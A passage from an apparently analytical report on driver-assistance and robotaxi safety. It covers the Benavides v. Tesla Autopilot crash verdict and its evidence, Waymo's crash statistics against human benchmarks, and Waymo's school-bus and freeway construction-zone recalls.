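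Tesla then acknowledged that it had held the snapshot on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. An Autopilot engineer testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Tesla's acknowledgment and the engineer's testimony could both be true if somebody had removed the packaged file or its index entry while the unpacked contents survived elsewhere. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data.

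### What the snapshot added

The snapshot let the plaintiffs reconstruct what the car had detected. Greentheonly used the snapshot to make an annotated video, which the jury watched. The table converts the distances in evidence into travel times at an assumed steady speed of 62 mph.

| Distance | Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | An attentive driver could have seen the junction |
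| Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs' reading of separate log data |
| About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | The video shows the car detecting a vehicle |
| About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | Autopilot shut itself off, without recording a cause |
| About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian |

The car had also detected the stop sign and the end of the road, but it sounded no collision warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Both systems could work at up to 90 mph. In the video, the car's planned path ran straight through the Tahoe.

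Both sides relied on the video. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it was "an amazingly helpful piece of information" because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had located the danger and failed to warn anyone. Both readings can be true, which is one reason a jury could blame both the driver and the manufacturer.

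The distances matter more than either lawyer's description. At 62 mph, a car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly 160 feet to stop. A warning at 170 feet would have come too late, because a driver who took a second and a half to respond would have traveled 136 feet before braking. Immediate automatic braking at that distance might barely have stopped the car in time. A warning at 350 feet could have given even a distracted driver enough room to stop. The case for a missed warning is much stronger if the plaintiffs were right about the radar.

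US rules standardise a far smaller record. Part 563, a federal regulation, lists what an event data recorder must store if a carmaker chooses to install one. The basic list includes speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on, recorded twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. The recorder also stores the force of the impact and the state of the seat belts and airbags. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted an amendment that lengthens the pre-crash period to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, for later models.

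| Question about the crash | Recorder under Part 563 | Tesla's snapshot and logs |
|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the driver pressing the accelerator or brake? | Yes | Yes |
| Was Autopilot steering? | Not on the required list | Yes |
| What had the sensors detected, and when? | No | Yes |
| What path had the software planned? | No | Yes |

On its own, the standard record would have helped Tesla, because it would have shown a speeding car with its accelerator pressed and nothing about whether its sensors had detected the Tahoe. The recorders in the United Nations rules of June 2026 are for automated driving, not driver assistance such as Autopilot.

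Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data and that he could not recover the file from a similar crash today. The car itself can also be lost. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to tell their insurer to keep a wrecked car until somebody has established what happened, because insurers usually write such cars off.

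### How a court tests a machine's record

The party that offers the file as evidence must first authenticate it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, that means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the file is what the party says it is. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify a forensic copy in writing, usually by comparing hash values. A hash value is a number computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the number. Authentication requires little proof, and it can establish that a file came from McGee's car without establishing that the car's sensors were accurate.

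Interpreting the file takes an expert, and the test for admitting expert testimony is stricter. Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show it is more likely than not that the witness is qualified, used a reliable method and will help the jury. The judge decides whether the jury may hear the testimony but does not decide whether the expert is right. If the method is sound, the other side has to expose any weak conclusions through cross-examination and its own evidence.

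In *Benavides*, each side tried to exclude the other's experts, and Bloom granted each request only in part. Tesla objected that Moore and Cummings were speculating. Cummings had conceded that she had no scientific study or data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. The plaintiffs objected to crash tests by Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, arguing that the conditions differed too much from those in Key Largo. An auditor who stages a track test before deployment faces the same difficulty, since the test conditions can differ from those on the road.

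Tesla renewed its objection after the verdict. It argued that neither expert had identified a 2019 car with all the features they wanted, and that its own tests showed that none of that year's best cars could have avoided the crash. The tests are relevant to whether automatic braking was feasible, but they do not refute the complaint that Autopilot should not have been available on that road.

A machine's output can also reach a jury with no expert to explain it. Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might present a program's conclusion by itself and avoid the reliability test. Proposed Federal Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if that evidence would have to satisfy Rule 702 when given by a witness. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until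 February 2026. Under the usual rulemaking timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

The rule would probably have changed little in *Benavides*, because the plaintiffs had an expert to explain the data, but the snapshot shows why somebody proposed it. The label "pedestrian" at 116 feet is a conclusion that software drew from camera images. It is excellent evidence of what the software had concluded at that moment, but weaker evidence that a person was standing exactly there. A plaintiff who relied on the label alone to prove the person's presence and position would need to show how often such labels are wrong.

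### Sanctions for evidence that goes missing

The plaintiffs asked Bloom to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it, or at least by treating the defect as proved. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37 allows such penalties when a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, but courts usually reserve them for wilful or bad-faith violations that harm the other side and that a milder penalty would not remedy. If a party has permanently lost electronic data, a separate part of the rule lets a judge tell the jury to assume the data was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

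By the time Bloom ruled, in April 2025, the plaintiffs had their data and several months to prepare with it. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the cost of recovering it. This leaves an awkward incentive, because recovering a file weakens the plaintiffs' case for a severe penalty, but if they fail to recover it, they may not be able to prove that it ever existed. European law deals with undisclosed evidence partly by letting courts presume a defect.

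The episode still hurt Tesla at trial. According to Tesla's motion, three witnesses testified only about the data. Bloom eventually ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, which concern the conduct that caused the harm, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla's complaint is fair, because nothing done to a file after the crash could change the car's design, and the judge had already declined to find a deliberate cover-up. Cummings told reporters she thought the jury had based its punitive award on a cover-up, but she was not on the jury, and the jurors did not have to give reasons.

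*Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 over documents about vehicle testing, in a different fatal-crash suit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says the trial judge in this case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations that month, but it appears to confuse the two cases.

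### Documents written before the crash

Much of the plaintiffs' case relied on material from before McGee's drive. In its manual, Tesla warned that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, and that the driver had to stay fully attentive. Yet Tesla let drivers turn Autosteer on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, mostly unlit, where people often parked and walked.

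The manual's warning would define the operational design domain in a safety case, but in court it became evidence that Tesla knew the limit and left drivers to enforce it. Tesla replied that Level 2 systems work this way because the driver decides when to use them. This is consistent with the industry's definitions, but it depends on drivers knowing the limit, and McGee had never read the manual. That gave Tesla a defence, because Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning cannot cause an injury if the user never read it. Bloom still let the claim proceed, partly because the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, where its warnings might be hard to find.

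The NTSB had warned about the same weakness. After another Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Williston in 2016, it asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers' attention more effectively. Tesla did not respond. This history was harder to use in court because the Board's accident reports are barred from civil damages cases, and the two sides fought before trial over the NTSB material and evidence of other crashes, as Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) summarises.

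Tesla also had records of McGee's driving. Autopilot temporarily locks out a driver who ignores its warnings, which the experts called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months of owning the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. An in-service audit could have searched for drivers with this pattern, much as an auditor at Uber could have sampled the footage of its safety drivers.

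After the crash, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name encouraged too much trust, and Tesla issued a recall. These later findings cannot show what Tesla knew in April 2019. They are better evidence that a safer design was possible, although under Florida law the question is still whether it was possible in 2019. Cummings thought the software issued in the recall would "probably" have prevented the crash by suspending McGee's access to Autopilot that day.

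The plaintiffs also used public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Bloom allowed statements about Autopilot in general, as evidence of what ordinary buyers might expect, but excluded predictions about future self-driving cars. Tesla says the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly violated that ruling. McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase, which weakens them as an explanation of his behaviour, but the consumer-expectation test concerns what an ordinary buyer would expect.

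### How 33% of the fault became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Under this division, called comparative fault, a civil jury can hold both an inattentive driver and a manufacturer responsible for the same death, an option the criminal court in the Uber case lacked. No formula produces these percentages, and the jury did not explain them.

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was 33%, or $42.57 million. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's $86.43 million from Tesla. McGee was not a defendant and had settled with the plaintiffs separately. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to $242.57 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so the division of fault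 did not reduce them. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

The plaintiffs had to prove a defect only on the balance of probabilities. For punitive damages, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group that supports Tesla's appeal, argues that a company that followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings cannot have committed either. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. That precedent makes the $200 million in punitive damages the most vulnerable part of the verdict.

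Even if the court upholds punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would permit up to $387 million. The Chamber wants the court to use only Tesla's share. Otherwise, it argues, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. It also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to roughly the amount of Tesla's share of the compensation.

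| Possible outcome on appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
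| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upheld liability, they asked it to remove the punitive damages or reduce them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

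### Does liability deter safety technology?

All the briefs for Tesla warn that the verdict will discourage innovation, and the Chamber's is the most detailed on this point. The plaintiffs claimed that this car needed restrictions by road type, a camera facing the driver and braking for hazards outside its lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. The Chamber argues that a manufacturer could therefore reduce its exposure by leaving driver assistance out, even if such systems prevent more deaths than they cause. It also expects juries to judge old designs by newer ones, since features that are rare when a car is built may be common by the time of the trial.

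Some proposed remedies carry their own risks. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing, and the driver behind may hit it. Uber's engineers had the same worry when they built a one-second delay into their software. A jury sees the person a more sensitive system might have saved but not the people its false alarms would have hurt.

The argument is much weaker when applied to the restriction by road type. Autopilot's cruise control already limited the car to 45 mph away from highways and limited-access roads, so the software must have had some way to distinguish those roads from others. Tesla could apparently have used the same information to keep Autosteer off on Card Sound Road. Drivers would have lost a convenience only where Tesla had already told them in the manual not to use it, and the emergency brakes could have stayed on.

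Liability can also encourage safer design. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought a Tesla or accepted its terms. If the manufacturer never pays for injuries to bystanders, it has less financial reason to prevent the inattention that its product makes easier. The Chamber predicts in its brief that companies "may increasingly abandon" safety features, but it names no company that has done so because of this verdict, so the size of the effect is unknown. A large, unpredictable punitive award probably deters companies more than a 33% share of the compensation, because they can estimate and insure against that share far more easily.

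Causation is the harder problem for the plaintiffs. Their experts agreed that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator. He might have reached for his phone anyway, or hesitated because nothing else was steering. The snapshot recorded what the car detected and did in the last seconds before the crash, but no recorder could show what McGee would have done without Autopilot.

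## Waymo: a safety prediction tested by a fleet

Unlike a jury, which judges one crash after it has happened, a company about to launch a driverless taxi has to estimate how often it will crash in future. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, develops and operates driverless taxis. It opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020 and was running cars in 15 US metropolitan areas by November 2026, so there is now a long driving record to compare with its predictions.

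### How many miles would be enough

The simplest evidence of safety is a record without crashes. Suppose crashes of a given kind happen independently, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. After *n* miles without such a crash, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. The delivery robot's three million kilometres came from the same formula. The formula also applies to encounters. If a car has handled 300 roundabouts without a mistake, its failure rate at similar roundabouts is probably no more than one in 100.

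Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, more than any developer could drive before launch.

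Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes less driving to test a fleet's rate of them. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets where it operates have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and 3.77 crashes with any injury. A fleet could show that it was below the serious-injury rate by driving 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, and below the any-injury rate by driving 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Neither result would be strong evidence about deaths unless deaths fell in proportion to injuries.

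The formula also assumes that the car stays the same, but its software can change, as MCAS did. A strict auditor would restart the count from zero after each update.

### How Waymo decides to release a version

Waymo cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before deployment, so it combines several kinds of weaker evidence. In simulation, its software drives through recorded or invented scenes, and engineers can vary each one, for example by making a pedestrian step out half a second later. Simulation can produce rare events on demand, but only those that someone has imagined or a car has already encountered. Waymo also compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard.

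Waymo's engineers have also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The 82% is more informative because many people who cause fatal crashes are speeding, drunk or distracted. Software that keeps to the speed limit and can't be impaired by alcohol would avoid a good share of those crashes even if its perception were mediocre.

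Staged release limits the harm if these predictions are wrong. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo starts on closed courses, then tests on public roads in phases. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix also grew gradually, from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Even if the 2020 cars had caused serious injuries at ten times the human rate, they would probably have caused none in 74,000 miles.

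The safety case brings this evidence together to support Waymo's top-level claim, the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's staff divide possible hazards among the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and service operations, set a criterion for each, and check every candidate release against these criteria. Waymo uses its crash record after release to check whether this process works.

Waymo announced third-party audits in 2025. The one it describes on its safety page covers Remote Assistance, which lets a car request information from a human about an unusual scene. The auditors found that the programme conforms to industry best practice. This process audit of a support service could not show whether the driving software recognises a closed lane. Waymo also refers to an "independent analysis" of its release process through the safety case, but does not name an outside body that carries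 it out.

### The crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes, and the recalculated intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

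| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. It counts injuries to anyone involved, whoever was at fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles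 and published in a peer-reviewed journal.

The benefit varies with the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. In front-to-rear crashes, they had 88, compared with an expected 169. A driverless car has less control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind.

Waymo's total distance is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question about deaths. Their calculation requires that no deaths occur over that distance, whereas Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries and says it has not yet driven far enough to report a result for fatal crashes alone. Waymo also pools the miles driven by every version of its software. This makes the average more precise, but a fault in the newest version could take months to show up in it.

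Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked Waymo's advantage with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

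Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent (68% to 89%). None of the 64 was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, and about a one-in-three chance of having none.

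### Objections to the comparison

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from the status quo, and that nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the right comparison depends on who would otherwise be driving. At one in the morning, a robotaxi may replace a drunk driver or a sober taxi driver, and Waymo notes that there are no public data on taxi crashes and mileage.

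Robotaxis often drive empty, so they carry fewer people who could get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashed cars. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% when somebody was inside. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much as injuries. Empty cars therefore explain part of the gap in injuries but not most of it.

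Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but their age seems to matter little. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90% lower than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% lower than for all human-driven cars.

The choice of benchmark matters much more. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Teoh and colleagues cover different years and areas, and they don't add unreported crashes or weight the figures towards busy districts. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with Teoh and colleagues' 1.49 would give a reduction of 55%, but that comparison is unfair to Waymo because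 its rate includes minor injuries that the police never heard about. Waymo's rate is still lower in each of these comparisons, but the exact percentage is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo's figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types, and it covers every company that files federal reports. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's, but a mix of crash types cannot show how often crashes happen.

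All these results cover only the conditions in which the cars drove. Analysts object that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cities in Waymo's comparison with human drivers get little snow. Waymo also has too few freeway miles for a separate result, so the comparison doesn't measure its safety on freeways, where it had the most trouble in 2026.

### School buses

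When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing, drivers must stop too, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly but drove on while a pupil was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

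Waymo's recall notice of 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers more than 3,000 vehicles. It describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said every affected car already had corrected software by the date of the notice. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that installation was complete on 17 November 2025 and that Waymo had reported no collisions.

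The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars. A recall query examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix.

This disproves any claim that the fix removed the fault, since one confirmed failure would be enough. It is weaker evidence that the fix achieved nothing, because the period after the fix was almost a year long and the fleet was growing fast. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with about 170 million in all the years before. They could have passed more buses while failing at a smaller share of those they met. To find out, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, as well as how many they passed, before and after the update.

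### How many clean encounters show that a fix works

The same 3/*n* formula gives the number of stopped buses a repaired car must handle correctly before the evidence supports a given claim. The right-hand column shows how much that number grows if the car fails once.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Encounters needed with no failure | Encounters needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at most once in 100 encounters | 300 | 470 |
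| Fails at most once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Fails at most once in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters and the fleet meets 200 stopped buses each school day. After 15 school days without a violation, Waymo could say that the new software was probably better than the old. To claim a tenfold improvement, it would need 150 such days, most of a school year. In the three weeks between the end of installation and the recall notice, the cars would have met only about 3,000 stopped buses. A clean record over that period would have been encouraging, but it would not have shown that the fault had become very rare.

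An auditor therefore has to count encounters with school buses, because the number of miles or months driven can be misleading. A fleet can drive tens of millions of miles in July without meeting a school bus. Tests with a hired bus on a closed road could supply hundreds of encounters in a week, but they would need to include difficult cases, such as a bus that is half hidden or on the far side of a junction.

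Someone also has to notice the failures. When a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the violation does not appear in Waymo's crash comparison. If a school district has no cameras on its buses, a month without recorded violations may only mean that nobody detected them.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo went through a similar cycle of failure, fix and further failure on freeways, this time within eight months.

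| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | One closed-lane event, then five in a single day |
| May | More incidents on 18 May; Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the software, under a recall of 3,871 cars |
| Later in the year | Freeway rides resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
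| 17 November | The order becomes public; Waymo has paused freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls, covering 4,488 cars |

InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes the April events, in which cars drove onto closed ramps or into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or entered it by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Cruise's pull-over rule had a comparable flaw. An entry in a recall database, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), says the June update was meant to make cars detect and avoid such zones. The autumn events therefore came after a fix, as did most of the school-bus violations.

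Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, police in San Francisco were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo car tried to overtake them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it.

The California DMV concluded that driverless freeway operation was "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said that cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after the May incidents (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The order to halt freeway rides applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its taxis still run on ordinary streets, and it still tests on freeways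 with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt.

The two recalls of 19 November have different remedies. One concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then something blocked its view of the officer. By 6 November, Waymo had finished updating the software to address this problem. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported at the end of November that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. For now, Waymo keeps the cars off freeways.

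Waymo used a similar stopgap after a recall in May over flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads. Restricting where a car may drive narrows its operational design domain. An auditor can almost immediately verify that such a restriction works, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Verifying a software fix that keeps the cars on the freeway requires thousands of encounters with closed lanes without a failure.

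Those encounters also have to be reasonably independent, but the freeway events came in clusters, with five on 19 April, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so a hundred cars passing one set of cones correctly provide little more evidence than one car doing so. Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To make its evidence convincing, Waymo should count separate closures with different layouts, lighting and weather, and treat every time the specialist had to take over as a failure.

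### A good average and a persistent defect

Waymo can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly at school buses and closures because those situations are rare and most of the failures hurt nobody. Even a defect that did cause serious injuries could be hard to detect in the average. If the school-bus fault seriously injured one child every 100 million miles, Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes would roughly double, from 0.011 to 0.021 per million miles, but it would still be 90% below the human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo reported driving over four million miles a week in its 170-million-mile update, so a child would be seriously hurt about every six months.

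The listed failures don't disprove the average either. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and the 19 violations in Austin do not show whether Waymo's cars do so more or less often than people. Unlike a human driver's mistake, a fault in shared software affects every car in the fleet, so it is more dangerous while it lasts. It is also easier to correct once engineers understand it, because one good update repairs every car.

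A city or health department needs the average rate per mile to judge whether robotaxis will reduce injuries overall, and an insurer needs it to set a premium. A school district needs the failure rate at its own bus stops. NHTSA needs the bus-stop failure rate before and after the update to judge the recall, and the California DMV needs the failure rate at closures to decide about freeways. Waymo needs both the average rate and the local failure rates as a developer, for each new version of the software, and it needs the local rates as an operator to decide where to send cars the next day.

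Neither figure explains a particular accident. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

### Deploying early and learning from use

Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows that nobody can prove a driverless car safe enough by test-driving it before launch, so any launch involves risk. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued that society should take that risk fairly early. They modelled releasing cars only slightly safer than the average driver and waiting for nearly perfect ones. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, because human drivers go on killing people during the wait and the cars improve with use. Waymo cites this research on its safety page.

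Waymo's cars drove 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. Over that distance, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 21 serious-injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at the average rate in the company's own record, would have had about one. If each of those miles replaced a human-driven mile, keeping the whole fleet off the road for those six months to repair the school-bus software would have led to about 20 more serious-injury crashes. This is a strong argument against withdrawing the whole fleet over a fault that has not yet hurt anybody.

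Some of those miles did not replace human driving, however. Robotaxis travel empty between passengers, and people may take trips they would otherwise have skipped. Such miles add risk however safe the car is, and Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. Whether injury crashes increase overall depends on how many human-driven miles the cars replace. With an 82% reduction, they increase only if Waymo's cars drive more than about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they take off the road. That leaves a generous margin, but Waymo miscalculates it when it says total driving would have to grow by more than 80% for crashes to increase.

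A more serious objection is that the cars put people at risk who have not agreed to take part in a test. Passengers choose to ride in a Waymo car, but a road worker behind a row of cones or a child getting off a bus has made no such choice and may never use the service. The known defects endanger a few identifiable groups, while the people the cars save are spread across the city and will never know it. If a road worker asks why the cars came back to the freeway before anyone had shown that the June fix worked, pointing to a lower total number of injuries does not answer the question.

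The argument for early deployment also depends on learning, and Waymo learned slowly in these two cases. It updated its software for school buses in November 2025 and for construction zones in June 2026, but its cars kept making both mistakes. Kalra and Groves's case for accepting imperfect cars is much weaker for a fault the company knows about but has failed to fix, because people then bear the risk without getting the improvement that was supposed to justify it.

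Regulators can restrict where and when a fleet drives without grounding all of it. California's order keeps Waymo off freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, but allows it on city streets, where its record is good. A similar rule could keep the cars away from school-bus routes at the start and end of the school day until they had encountered enough buses under supervision. Human drivers, who crash more often on average, would cover some of those trips, but the repair would no longer be tested around children at bus stops.

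The failure rate per encounter will matter more as the fleet grows. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. If the software did not improve and each car met as many buses as before, violations would increase fivefold with no change in the failure rate or the crash average.

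## The United Nations rules of June 2026 and Britain's 2024 Act

Waymo sets its own criteria for releasing new versions of its software, and no US federal rule requires anyone outside the company to check them. On 24 June 2026, governments at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva adopted two sets of rules meant to open such decisions to inspection, both before vehicles go on sale and while they are in use. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but China, Japan and the United States also take part. Britain had already passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers matters that the UN rules leave to each country, such as who runs a driverless vehicle and who investigates its accidents.

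### Type approval and self-certification

UN Regulation No. 185 suits countries that use type approval. It comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer approved by one authority need not seek approval again in every other country that applies the regulation. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries that use self-certification, such as the United States. Both call for a safety management system, credible tests, a safety case, in-service monitoring and a data recorder.

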